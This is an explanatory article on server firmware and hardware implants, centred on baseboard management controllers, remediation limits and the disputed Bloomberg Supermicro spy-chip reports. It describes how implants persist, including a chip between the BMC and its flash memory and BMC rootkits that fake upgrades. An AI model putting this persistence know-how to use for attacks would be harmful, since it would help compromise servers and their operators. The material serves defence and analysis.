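# Hardware implants in server supply chains: the disputed Supermicro claims and their weight in AI takeover scenarios

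## Where malicious code or circuitry can sit in a server, and what removes it

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny spy chips on server motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro. The companies involved denied it, and nobody has shown such a board in public. True or not, the report raised the question of whether an attacker can compromise a server's hardware so deeply that wiping the machine doesn't remove their access.

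### The layers of a server

A server is a computer built to run unattended, usually in a data centre. Its administrators deal mostly with the operating system, such as Linux or Windows, which is stored on a disk and runs the server's programs. Antivirus tools also work at this level and can detect little or nothing that starts before the operating system or runs elsewhere in the machine.

Firmware is software that sits below the operating system and is stored on a device's own memory chip. The US standards agency NIST notes that this memory is non-volatile. It keeps its contents without power, so turning a machine off and on again does not change the firmware.

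The main firmware is called BIOS or, under the newer standard, UEFI. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014) describes it as the first software that the main processor executes at power-on, apart from some code built into the silicon. It tests and prepares the hardware, then loads the operating system, so malicious code at this stage runs before any security product has started. *New UEFI Rootkit* (Schneier on Security, 2022) quotes a description of UEFI as "an OS in its own right", stored in a flash chip soldered to the motherboard. This type of chip is called SPI flash, after the Serial Peripheral Interface, a simple and rather slow connection that needs only four signal wires in its basic form.

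A typical server also contains a second, smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), with its own processor, memory and SPI flash. The circuit board sits beneath all this software and carries the chips and the copper traces that connect them. The chips are the lowest layer. Their circuits are formed at the factory, and no ordinary update changes them.

A real machine is more complicated than this description. Network cards, disk controllers and video cards run their own firmware. In *Modchips of the State*, a talk on whether Bloomberg's story was technically feasible, Hudson (2018) cites a fellow engineer's remark that a PC is just several embedded devices presented as one machine. Most of the argument about Supermicro, though, concerns the BMC.

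### The baseboard management controller

Markettos, a hardware-security researcher at Cambridge, explains in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* that a baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators reboot a server or reinstall its operating system over the network, so they don't have to walk to a machine that has crashed. The BMC on the Supermicro board in Bloomberg's illustrations had a 400 MHz processor, roughly what a mobile phone had in the mid-2000s. Its 32 MiB firmware appeared to contain a complete Linux system.

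The BMC runs whenever the server has mains power. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, defines it as a trusted component that allows remote control "even when the system is shut down". In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) adds that it starts before the main processor executes anything and stops only when someone cuts the power.

The BMC also has a network connection, through its own port or one it shares with the rest of the server. It can present a disk image to the server as though someone had plugged in a USB drive, which is how administrators install an operating system remotely. It can also relay the screen and keyboard. To do this, many BMCs act as a basic graphics card on PCI Express, the fast internal connection between the processor and its devices.

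That last arrangement gives many BMCs access to the server's main memory, because a device on PCI Express can read and write memory without involving the main processor. Moore describes one HP controller with a 16-megabyte window onto the server's memory. In 2019 researchers used it to recover the keys of NotPetya, a destructive malware program, from a machine it had locked. The operating system cannot observe such access. How far the access extends depends on the model. Regenscheid writes only that BMCs can "often" read system memory, and a cluster administrator commenting on Markettos's post reported checking a server whose BMC did not appear as a PCI Express device.

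Careful operators keep BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet. This helps, but Hudson points out that a BMC able to write to main memory can still insert code into the running server and send data out through the server's ordinary traffic, and nobody watching the management network would notice.

Wood (2018), in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, calls the baseboard management controller (BMC) "the most privileged security domain in the system", meaning that whoever controls it can also compromise the main firmware and the operating system. Its defences are weak for a component with this much control, and the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that organisations frequently overlook them. The guidance NSA issued with CISA, quoted at length in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, lists antivirus suites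 and intrusion detection among the tools that do not help against a compromised BMC. AI servers also rely on BMCs, and NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* gives the company's DGX H100 as an example.

### Three kinds of compromise

A **firmware implant** is malicious code written into a device's firmware, with no physical change to the device. An attacker who has broken into a server over the network can sometimes install one remotely. In principle, a defender can find it by reading the flash chip and comparing its contents with a clean copy.

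A **hardware implant** is a physical component that someone secretly adds to a finished design or swaps into it, usually on the circuit board. Installing one requires access to the board or to the factory's instructions for making the board. Bloomberg's spy chips would be hardware implants. In the design that Wood and Hudson both worked through, the chip sits on the line between the SPI flash and the BMC and only has to alter some of the data as the BMC loads its firmware. The malicious data never enter the flash chip, so, as Wood notes, an audit of that chip will not detect them.

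A **hardware trojan** is a malicious change to the circuitry inside a chip, made during design or manufacturing. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then carries out. It adds no part to the board, and the firmware can be entirely genuine.

The evidence for firmware implants is strong, but it does little to show that anyone has ever planted a chip. Popular accounts often obscure this difference by calling every kind of implant a "hardware backdoor".

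### What each repair removes

In security, persistence is an attacker's ability to keep access after defenders try to remove it, and remediation means the steps those defenders take. The table lists these steps from least to most effort. For each row, we assume the defender has also done everything in the rows above.

| Step | Malware in the operating system | Implant in main firmware | Implant in BMC firmware | Hardware implant on the board | Hardware trojan in a chip |
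|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | Survives if saved to disk | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Reinstall the operating system | Gone | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Rewrite main firmware | Gone | Gone, if the rewrite is complete | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Rewrite BMC firmware | Gone | Gone | Gone, if the infected BMC does not handle the rewrite | Survives | Survives |
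| Replace the board | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless the new board has one too | Survives if the same chip is on the new board or in reused parts |
| Replace with parts from another source | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless that source is compromised too | Gone, unless both sources use the same chip |

*LoJax* (Boutin and Vachon, 2018) describes a main-firmware implant that could survive a reinstall of the operating system and that the hacking group Sednit had used against real targets. Just before the operating system started, a small driver in the firmware wrote two files onto the Windows disk and changed a setting so that Windows would run one of them at startup. A fresh copy of Windows, or a new disk, therefore received the same files at the next boot. Secure Boot, which checks that the software loading the operating system is genuine, would not have stopped this, because its checks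 rely on the contents of the flash chip being genuine. Boutin and Vachon recommend rewriting the flash chip or, if the owner cannot do that, replacing the motherboard. An ordinary firmware upgrade might also work if it overwrote the whole region that holds the main firmware.

Malware in BMC firmware can survive an attempt to rewrite that firmware. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reported on iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz found in the firmware of iLO, HP's version of the BMC. Attackers had used it since 2020 to stay in servers through reinstalls of the operating system. When an administrator tried to upgrade the iLO firmware, the malware displayed a fake upgrade and then a fake new version number. Security Affairs' *New iLOBleed Rootkit, the first time ever that malware targets iLO firmware* quotes Amnpardaz's conclusion that the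 malware "cannot be removed by firmware upgrades".

HPE, the manufacturer, correctly told customers that it had patched the underlying flaw in 2017. In the HPE forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a member of Amnpardaz's staff replied that the patch did nothing for a machine already infected. On a clean machine, an attacker could put the older, vulnerable firmware back, infect it and then upgrade it again. More generally, a defender who updates the BMC through the BMC relies on the code that needs removing. Surer methods are to write the flash chip directly with an external programmer or to fit a new chip that the owner has programmed, but both require sending somebody to the machine.

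The two firmware steps are not independent, because if a defender cleans only one kind of firmware, the other may reinfect it. NVIDIA's researchers tested a BMC they had taken over and confirmed that it could write to the flash chip holding the server's main firmware. They used this access to switch off Secure Boot. Access can also run the other way. Moore describes widely used controllers that shipped with hardware bridges through which privileged software on the server could read and write the BMC's memory.

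Hardware implants survive all of this, because rewriting a chip does not affect the component beside it. Some high-security sites replace their flash chips with ones they have programmed themselves, but Hudson doubts that even this works reliably, for the same reason. However, an implant that alters particular parts of the firmware relies on those parts being in specific locations, and Hudson allows that a sufficiently different version could stop it from working. "Survives" in the table therefore means that the component is still there, not necessarily that the attacker still has access.

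Replacing the board removes an implant added only to that board. If the attacker altered the production run, a replacement of the same model may carry the same chip, which is the reason for the last row. Wood recommends buying components from several vendors and factories, and varying shipping routes to guard against interdiction, in which an attacker intercepts equipment in transit, alters it and sends it on. Different brands may still use the same chip. Wood describes the BMC in Supermicro's boards as a very common product of another company, ASPEED, and switching to another brand that uses the same chip would not protect the buyer from a trojan inside it.

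Official guidance offers limited help at this level. Regenscheid states that the 2014 guidelines do not attempt to prevent tampering in the supply chain or physical replacement of the firmware chip. NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience recommend mechanisms that protect firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. They also warn that a successful attack could leave a system permanently unusable or in need of reprogramming by its manufacturer.

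### Three grades of evidence

Claims about these attacks rest on very unequal support, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

**Found in real use** means that investigators recovered the malicious code or circuitry from a victim's machine, or that an attacker's own records show it in operation. LoJax qualifies because ESET, the security company that published the analysis, found the malicious module in the firmware of at least one machine. iLOBleed also qualifies, but on somewhat weaker evidence, because only one firm discovered it and neither the attackers nor their way in was identified.

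**Demonstrated by researchers** means that someone has built a proof of concept showing that an attack can work, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it. NVIDIA's team, for example, found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely deployed BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. Such a demonstration doesn't establish whether an attacker could make the attack reliable, cheap and small enough for a real operation.

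**Alleged or conjectured** covers the remaining cases, in which someone asserts that an attack happened, or argues that one could, but produces neither the device nor a working model. Bloomberg's account of the Supermicro boards belongs here unless someone finds a board with the implant, regardless of how many sources Bloomberg had.

Each grade applies to a specific claim and can change. Moore traces attacks on BMCs over twelve years: researchers published design flaws in 2013, ransomware operators were getting in through BMCs by 2018, Amnpardaz reported its implant in 2021, and in 2025 CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The lack of a known case is also weaker evidence where few people can look. Boutin and Vachon could confirm that LoJax was on a real machine only because ESET had recently built a scanner that reads firmware. Amnpardaz's employee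 wrote on the HPE forum in January 2022 that there was no trusted way to verify a server's iLO firmware directly, and Amnpardaz released a tool to do so later that month.

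## The case that spy chips were planted on Supermicro boards

Two Bloomberg reporters, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, made the case in two long articles. "The Big Hack" appeared in October 2018. Robertson and Riley's *The Long Hack* (2021) followed in February 2021, with more sources and a wider set of accusations. Supermicro, which is based in San Jose, California, would have been a sensible target. According to the 2018 article, as Krebs on Security (2018) quotes it, the company sold more server motherboards than almost anyone else, and contractors in China made nearly all of them. (Supermicro's more recent troubles are a separate matter: Stanciuc (2026), in *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*, reported on an inquiry into the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China.)

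### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

Robertson and Riley dated the discovery to 2015, when Amazon was considering buying Elemental, a video-compression company. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), hired an outside firm to check Elemental's security. Elemental's staff sent several servers to Ontario, where the testers found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not part of the board's design. Amazon told the US authorities. According to Meyer's (2018) summary, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, Supermicro servers had apparently also reached Defense Department data centres and CIA drone operations.

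The chips were grey or off-white and looked like signal conditioning couplers, a common small component. They connected to the BMC, and unnamed US officials said the chips allowed attackers to modify the server's operating system and control the machine remotely. Their size varied slightly with the board model, which suggested to the reporters that the attackers had supplied different factories with different batches. A person who had seen pictures said that in one case the chips were thin enough to fit between the board's fibreglass layers.

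Two officials said that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army had inserted the chips during manufacturing. US spy agencies used intercepted communications, informants and phone tracking to trace the chips to four subcontractors' factories. Middlemen had asked those factories to change the board's design and offered them bribes. Intelligence officials had reportedly warned the White House in the first half of 2014 that China's military was preparing to insert the chips.

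The article also discussed Apple at length. Three senior insiders said Apple had found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in the summer of 2015, after noticing odd network activity and firmware problems. Two of them said Apple had reported the incident to the FBI. Investigators eventually put the number of affected companies at almost 30, including a major bank and several government contractors.

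Some public events fit this account. Apple stopped using Supermicro, and Amazon sold its Beijing data-centre equipment to a Chinese partner. The Register's *Decoding the Chinese Super Micro super spy-chip super-scandal* (2018) noted that both happened at about the right time. The timing is only weak support, though, because both companies gave other explanations. Apple blamed an infected driver from Supermicro's customer website, and Amazon cited Chinese rules for foreign cloud providers.

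Robertson and Riley wrote that 17 people, all anonymous, had confirmed "the manipulation of Supermicro's hardware and other elements of the attacks". Six were current or former senior national security officials, three were Apple insiders and two worked inside AWS. The article did not categorize the other six, and it described most of its remaining sources only as a "person" familiar with some part of the story. Given the phrase "and other elements", some of the 17 may have confirmed something other than the chips.

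### The telecom company

Days later Bloomberg published a follow-up, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) also ran. This one named its source, Yossi Appleboum, co-chief executive of the hardware-security firm Sepio Systems. He said a large US telecom company had hired his firm to scan its data centres and had found and removed a manipulated Supermicro server in August 2018.

Sepio's software had detected that the server appeared on the network as two devices, both sending traffic under the same trusted identity. Appleboum and the company's technicians then inspected the machine and concluded that someone had built an implant into its Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable. They based this on the connector's sides, which were metal instead of plastic. Appleboum said the metal was needed to carry heat away from a hidden chip. Western intelligence contacts told him that the device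 came from a subcontractor's factory in Guangzhou.

Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, and three experts who had studied foreign implants for the Defense Department said that Sepio's detection method was sound. He is the only named person in any of the three articles who claims to have examined a tampered Supermicro server himself. But he described a different implant from the one in "The Big Hack", in a different component, and Sepio could not analyse the chip after the client took the server away. The metal sides are weak evidence of tampering, since Ethernet sockets commonly have metal housings for shielding. Appleboum also said that he had seen similar manipulation in other vendors' equipment, and called Supermicro "a victim", like everyone else.

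### What Bloomberg added in 2021

For *The Long Hack*, Robertson and Riley interviewed over 50 people in government, the armed forces and private companies. They argued that the 2018 article had captured only part of a longer campaign. Only some of the interviewees spoke about added chips, and several of the new incidents involved firmware or ordinary malware.

| Incident | What the attackers allegedly altered | Who described it |
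|---|---|---|
| Lenovo laptops used by US forces in Iraq, 2008 | **Added chip**, in another company's product | A Marine network manager, testifying in a 2010 criminal case; three former officials |
| Pentagon servers sending data to China, found in 2010 | **Firmware**: the BIOS | Six former senior officials |
| Extra components on Supermicro motherboards, from 2014 | **Added chip** | Seven former officials who had attended briefings; executives who had received warnings; others below |
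| Breach at Intel, 2014 | **Neither**: malware in a ZIP file from Supermicro's update site | Two people who saw Intel's presentation; Intel confirmed a contained incident |
| Two steel-industry companies outside the US, 2015 and 2018 | **Unclear**: an infection through the update site | One consultant |
| US contract manufacturer, 2018 | **Firmware**: a BIOS update from the same site | One consultant; Bloomberg saw parts of a written report |

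The Pentagon case is the most detailed of these. According to two people with direct knowledge, the implant consisted of two pieces of code. The first sat among the instructions that control the order of startup, where it was hard to erase or update. It fetched the second from unused space in the BIOS chip. The combined program then loaded into the server's main memory and periodically sent out data about the machine and its network. One official said the Pentagon had found it in thousands of servers.

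Investigators found the same code in Supermicro servers that different factories had built at different times, and nothing similar in other vendors' machines. They inferred that someone had introduced it at the design stage, and six former officials said this pointed to Chinese infiltration of Supermicro's BIOS engineering. The 2018 article instead described tampering at subcontractors. If the account is true, China had the motive and the access to compromise Supermicro's products. But the code would be a firmware implant, which does not show that anyone added a chip.

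Five former officials described an FBI counterintelligence inquiry that began around 2012. Agents obtained warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs spying on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. They used the warrants to monitor a small group of people connected to Supermicro who could alter its technology but were not senior executives. The former officials stressed that Supermicro itself was not a target. Three of them said the FBI had evidence that people working for China, knowingly or not, had infiltrated the company, but they would not describe the evidence. Robertson and Riley did not know whether the inquiry had ended or, if it had, how. The Justice Department has neither acknowledged the inquiry nor announced any charges.

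By Bloomberg's chronology, the FBI found the added chips in 2014 at the earliest, so something else must have prompted the inquiry that began in 2012.

### What the named sources vouched for

The 2021 article had one obvious advantage over its predecessor: several sources spoke on the record, though what they claimed varied a good deal.

Jay Tabb, who ran the FBI's national security branch from 2018 until January 2020, was the most senior of those who discussed Supermicro by name. He called the company "the perfect illustration" of how vulnerable American firms are to "potential nefarious tampering" when they manufacture in China, and said that the Chinese government had been doing this for a long time. He declined to discuss the specifics of the FBI's inquiry and did not say that anyone had found a chip. Frank Figliuzzi, who led FBI counterintelligence until 2012, spoke in similar terms.

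Mike Janke, co-founder of the venture capital firm DataTribe, went much further. He said that in early 2018 the FBI briefed two security companies he advises, and that they then examined "the actual tampered Supermicro boards" and confirmed the added chips. "This is real," he said, "and the government knows it." His account is the best evidence in either article for the chips themselves, because it describes forensic work on physical boards by people outside the government. However, he heard about that work from the two companies, which he did not name because they are not allowed to discuss it publicly.

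Three others repeated what officials had told them. Mukul Kumar, formerly chief security officer of the chip designer Altera, said FBI agents had warned him in 2015 of a chip that was "calling home" to China. Altera did not use Supermicro products, so he had nothing to inspect. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, recalled a briefing from Air Force officials, who said the attackers had designed the chip into the board so that it would pass quality tests. Darren Mott, a retired FBI official in Alabama, heard about "an additional little component" from a well-placed colleague in October 2018. "The Big Hack" came out that month, and Pixel Envy's *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious*, a self-described hobbyist's close reading of the 2021 article, suggests the colleague may simply have been describing that story.

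### The argument from the number of sources

The number and variety of Bloomberg's sources is a fair argument for the claim. They worked at Apple, Amazon, several federal agencies and private security firms. According to Boing Boing's summary of the dispute, Bloomberg suggested that people in such different organisations were unlikely to collude in a hoax. Brian Krebs, who writes Krebs on Security, had also heard similar allegations about Supermicro earlier in 2018, but he tried hard to verify them and could not. Norway's national security authority said it had been aware of "an issue" connected to Supermicro products since June 2018, though it could not confirm Bloomberg's details. Supermicro told investors in 2019 that intruders had repeatedly got into its network between 2011 and 2018, which shows that the company was a target.

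Collusion is unlikely, but the sources could still all be wrong if most of them relied on the same few findings. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security trainer who gave Bloomberg background for the 2018 article, examined this possibility in Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack* (2019) by trying to work out which of the article's 17 sources had supplied each claim. Many had confirmed undisputed facts, such as that Amazon reviewed Elemental's security or that factories in China assemble the boards. The description of the chips came from two people. One had seen a report that outside testers wrote for Amazon, and the other had seen photographs and X-ray images in a later report by Amazon's own security team.

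FitzPatrick concluded that the heart of the story rested on "1 or 2 sources". His matching involves a lot of guesswork, and Bloomberg may well have known more than it printed, but no source in the passages he annotates describes handling a chip. The Apple and Amazon accounts also support each other less than they seem to. Four of the six national security officials confirmed that Apple was a victim, but one US official said Apple had never given investigators access to its facilities or the tampered hardware. The officials must therefore have learned about chips at Apple from something other than examining its servers.

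The 2021 sources have a similar problem on a larger scale. Executives from ten companies and a city utility said that they had received warnings about Supermicro, and former chief information officers of four federal agencies said that the Defense Department had briefed them on added chips. These accounts are good evidence that the government was warning people, and the FBI probably would not name an American manufacturer in such warnings without some reason. But if the briefings all drew on one investigation, additional recipients add almost no evidence that the investigators were right. *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) reported that Matt Tait, a security researcher then at the University of Texas, objected to "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" for so large a claim.

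People retelling an account can also mistake altered firmware for added hardware. Robertson and Riley themselves open by describing the Pentagon's BIOS implant as "code hidden in chips". This is accurate, since a flash chip stores the BIOS, but a listener could easily think that someone had added a chip. The article may contain such a mix-up. Kumar recalled agents saying that the added chips affected "thousands of servers", whereas two former officials said that investigators had found them only in small batches. Another official gave the figure of "thousands" for the BIOS implant.

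### Details that engineers recognised

Several hardware specialists thought the 2018 article looked technically informed. In *Modchips of the State*, Hudson said Bloomberg's illustration showed the chip exactly where he would have put it, on an unused space between the BMC and its flash chip. He took this as a sign of proper technical review. Believers argue that a made-up story would probably have got this wrong.

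But the reporters had been talking to people who knew where such a chip should go. In a 2018 post on Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick reproduced a message he wrote in September 2017, thirteen months before the article, after someone sent him a photograph of a server motherboard. He had pointed out an empty space for a chip near the BMC's flash memory and suggested placing an implant there. Bloomberg had also asked him what a signal coupler looked like, and he had sent back an example. After publication, he said in a podcast transcribed by Gruber (2018) that every remotely technical detail seemed "lifted" from his own conversations about how implants work in theory. Because the details could have come from him, their accuracy is poor evidence of a real chip. They could still be true, and FitzPatrick wrote at the time that he was confident there was "some truth to the story".

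### The secrecy explanation

US agencies publicly disputed the 2018 article or said they knew nothing of the attack. Those who believe the article reply that counterintelligence work is meant to stay hidden, even from other parts of the government. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the FBI's cyber and counterintelligence teams were leading it and that the Department of Homeland Security might not have been involved, in which case it could deny the story in good faith. Krebs on Security adds that the military tends to classify supply-chain incidents as soon as it discovers them.

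Three officials said that in 2013 US leaders chose to leave the BIOS implant in Pentagon servers running, with countermeasures in place, so that American spies could study China's plans without alerting Beijing. US agencies might have kept quiet about added chips for the same reason. Counterintelligence inquiries also rarely lead to criminal charges, so the lack of any prosecution is only weak evidence that no chips were planted.

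This is a reasonable explanation of the government's silence. It works less well for Apple and Amazon, which issued detailed denials when they could have declined to discuss national security matters, as companies usually do in such cases. It also doesn't fit well with the number of people who say they knew. Kumar and Mott both heard about the chips in unclassified settings, and officials had briefed at least fifteen organisations.

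Bloomberg's sources included two former senior officials who said the technical details stayed classified, and several executives who complained that the warnings contained too little information to find a chip. Many people could therefore have known about the allegation while very few could check it. That would help explain why no customer has produced a board, but it also weakens the argument from numbers, because the people briefed couldn't tell whether the briefings were correct.

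The day after the first article, Riley said that "there is physical evidence out there in the world" and that it would be hard to keep more from emerging. Gruber (2021) later quoted these remarks against him. No such evidence had appeared in public by the time of the second article.

### Bruce Schneier's change of mind

Believers often cite Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who changed his view. In November 2018, he judged in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that the story was plausible but not real. He reasoned that a photograph would have surfaced by then if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, and that there were easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor into equipment. On 13 February 2021, the day after *The Long Hack* appeared, he quoted that verdict in a post titled *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on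 Computer Systems* and wrote, "I seem to have been wrong."

Schneier quoted Quinn's account of the Air Force briefing as his reason. That account is second-hand, and it answers neither of his earlier objections. There was still no photograph of a chip in 2021, and the new article itself described easier methods, such as altering BIOS code and compromising an update site. The claim that investigators found the chips only in small batches weakens his objection about the missing photograph, which assumed that the attackers had planted chips in large numbers, but Schneier did not make that argument.

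When readers challenged him in the comments, he replied that he had "more than the Bloomberg reporting to go on", because he knew that the Defense Department believed the threat was real and was funding research into defences. The department would have good reason to fund that research even if no one had tampered with Supermicro's boards.

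## The case that no such chips existed

Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied the story on the day it appeared, 4 October 2018. Companies accused of a security failure usually say little, or word their statements so that they can back away from them later. Amazon and Apple left themselves almost no room to do that, and their denials are the best evidence against the 2018 article. The government statements are weaker evidence than people often suppose, because they mostly concern what an agency knew.

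### What the companies denied

Steve Schmidt, chief information security officer of AWS, replied for Amazon in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. He wrote that Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips on Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system, and had not taken part in any government investigation. He also wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, which recommended some fixes but identified no problems with altered hardware. He said Amazon had not found malicious chips in Beijing either, and that its Chinese partner had owned the data centres there from the start.

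Bloomberg's account of the discovery seems to depend on someone who had seen a report by outside testers. If Amazon commissioned only one such report, the two sides disagree about its contents. According to Schmidt, Bloomberg admitted that it had never seen the report. But Amazon did not publish the report with its denial, so readers could not check Amazon's account either.

Apple (2018) was just as specific. It said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It also said that Bloomberg had the number of servers wrong (about 2,000, not 7,000) and that Siri had never run on Supermicro machines. Apple added that it was not under a gag order or any other confidentiality obligation, which answered the suspicion that the government had silenced it.

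Four days later George Stathakopoulos, Apple's head of information security, wrote to the leaders of two congressional committees and offered to brief their staff that week. The compromised servers had supposedly been contacting outside machines. In the letter, Apple (2018) stated that its security tools continuously scan for such traffic and that "Nothing was ever found." This is decent evidence against a chip that regularly contacted outside machines, but an implant that stayed idle or hid its messages in ordinary traffic could have escaped notice.

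Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab. Apple had earlier been less forthcoming about its trouble with Supermicro. iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018) quotes a 2017 news report in which a Supermicro executive said that Apple had complained of a compromise caused by downloaded firmware. Apple responded at the time that it was "not aware of" infected firmware on Supermicro's servers. A driver is not firmware, so that narrow statement could be true even though Apple had found the infected driver. Apple's 2018 denial is much broader and harder to read as only technically true.

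Supermicro's own denial carries less weight. *Super Micro Tells Senators No Evidence of Chinese Hardware Hack* (Dennis, 2018) reports on the company's letter to Senators Marco Rubio and Richard Blumenthal. The letter said that Supermicro had seen no evidence of unauthorised components and that no customer or government agency had told it of any. All of that could be true even if the chips existed, because in Bloomberg's version the attackers worked through subcontractors and the FBI kept what it knew from Supermicro.

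Sceptics put great weight on legal liability. Apple and Amazon are listed companies, and a knowingly false statement could expose them to regulators and shareholder lawsuits. They would also have had little to gain by lying. iMore points out that they would have been victims of the attack, with no known crime of their own to hide.

The usual reply is that the people who issued the denials did not know, but then Schmidt and Stathakopoulos would both have to be wrong about their own servers. They ran the security departments that would have handled such a discovery. Bloomberg's sources said that Apple had shared the details with few people, even internally, which could happen in a large company. But Apple said that it had investigated repeatedly over the previous year and that nobody on several teams had heard of the supposed inquiry.

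Still, the two denials cover only Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, and nearly all the others remain unnamed.

### What the governments said

No government agency said outright that the attack had not happened. On 5 October, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had no reason to doubt Apple's assessments, according to MacDailyNews. A day later the US Department of Homeland Security used nearly the same words about all the companies in the story, adding "at this time", as Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* (2018) reported. An agency that had never heard of the matter could honestly have made either statement, though people often cite them as denials by two governments.

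Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official and former White House cybersecurity coordinator, went further, telling a business audience that he had "pretty great access" and still did not have a lead to follow. "We're just befuddled," he said. CyberScoop's *NSA official* also quotes him as saying that worried company boards had ordered searches and "nobody's found anything". He asked anyone who knew about the tampering to contact the NSA, Homeland Security or the FBI. An official trying to keep an inquiry secret could have declined to comment, and would have had little reason to ask publicly for tips.

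Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said on 18 October, "We've seen no evidence of that, but we're not taking anything for granted" (CyberScoop, *Coats*, 2018). Coats oversaw the intelligence agencies as a group, so it is harder to argue that he would not have been told of an attack, though he did not rule one out.

The FBI, which was supposedly running the inquiry, said the least. Supermicro (2021) quotes the bureau's director, Christopher Wray, as warning officials to "be careful what you read", which is not a denial. A second-hand account comes from Bruce Sewell, Apple's former general counsel, who told Reuters that he phoned the FBI's general counsel, James Baker, in 2017 to ask about the supposed investigation. Baker called back a day later and said, as iMore quotes it, "Nobody here knows what this story is about." Baker was senior enough to find out, but he could hardly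 have revealed a classified inquiry to a company's lawyer.

In 2021 the NSA told Bloomberg that it "cannot confirm that this incident—or the subsequent response actions described ..." Supermicro presented this as the agency's response to all of Bloomberg's new claims. In Robertson and Riley's article, however, the statement concerns the account of altered BIOS code in Pentagon servers and the decision to leave that code running. On the added chips, the NSA said only that it stood by its 2018 comments. "Cannot confirm" is not a denial, since an agency might write it whether or not the events took place. The FBI, Homeland Security and Coats's former office, which had all commented publicly in 2018, declined to comment this time.

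Still, the NSA's position is awkward for Bloomberg. According to Robertson and Riley, Keith Alexander, who then directed the agency, played a central part in the 2013 decision. If so, people at the NSA had known for years about thousands of altered Supermicro servers when Joyce called himself befuddled. Joyce may have been telling the truth, since he was talking about chips, not BIOS code. But someone with his access who knew about the altered servers would presumably have found the chip claims less baffling. Either nobody had told him, or he misled his audience, or the Pentagon account is wrong in some important way.

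### The audit of December 2018

Supermicro hired an outside firm to test its boards shortly after the first article. On 11 December Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The company did not name the firm, but Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified it as Nardello & Co, citing a person familiar with the work.

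The sample included the type of board in Bloomberg's illustrations, boards bought by companies named in the article, and more recent products. Supermicro described "a range of functional tests". According to Menn's source, the investigators also examined software and design files and found no unauthorised parts or outgoing signals.

This is evidence against widespread tampering, but it is much weaker evidence against the small batches that Bloomberg described in 2021. Suppose one board in a thousand was altered, and the testers recognised every altered board they saw. A random sample of 100 boards would still contain no altered boards about 90% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. The testers would need roughly 3,000 boards for a 95% chance of including an altered one. Supermicro's letter does not give the sample size, and the company did not respond when Bloomberg asked who had chosen the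 sample.

Random sampling may also be the wrong assumption. If the attackers targeted particular customers, a board of the same model from a warehouse would be clean. It is unclear whether Nardello tested machines that Apple and Amazon had used. Supermicro wrote of boards "purchased by" the companies in the article, while Menn wrote of "versions that were sold to" Apple and Amazon, which could just mean the same models.

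The methods had limits too. A functional test would miss a dormant implant, because the board would still work. Finding an extra part requires comparing the physical board with its design, and neither account mentions X-rays, which might reveal a chip buried between layers. The design files would expose a chip added to Supermicro's own plans, but not one that a bribed factory had added to its copy.

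Supermicro argued more generally that its ordinary quality control should make an unplanned component stand out. It said that its employees work at the contractors' sites, that it tests every layer of every board, and that no single employee or contractor has unrestricted access to a complete design. Mike Quinn's Air Force briefers said such a component would not stand out, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without a board to examine.

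### The missing board

Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, a photograph of one or a technical analysis since 2018. This is more surprising because Supermicro's servers were common. *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg's Spy Chip Report* (Sverdlik, 2018) cites an estimate that the company shipped 175,000 of them in one quarter of 2018. Bloomberg had described roughly what the chip looked like and what it connected to, and anyone who found one would have become famous in the security industry. According to Joyce, companies did look. Pixel Envy adds that nothing in the 2021 article indicates that the reporters had seen a photograph or a board themselves.

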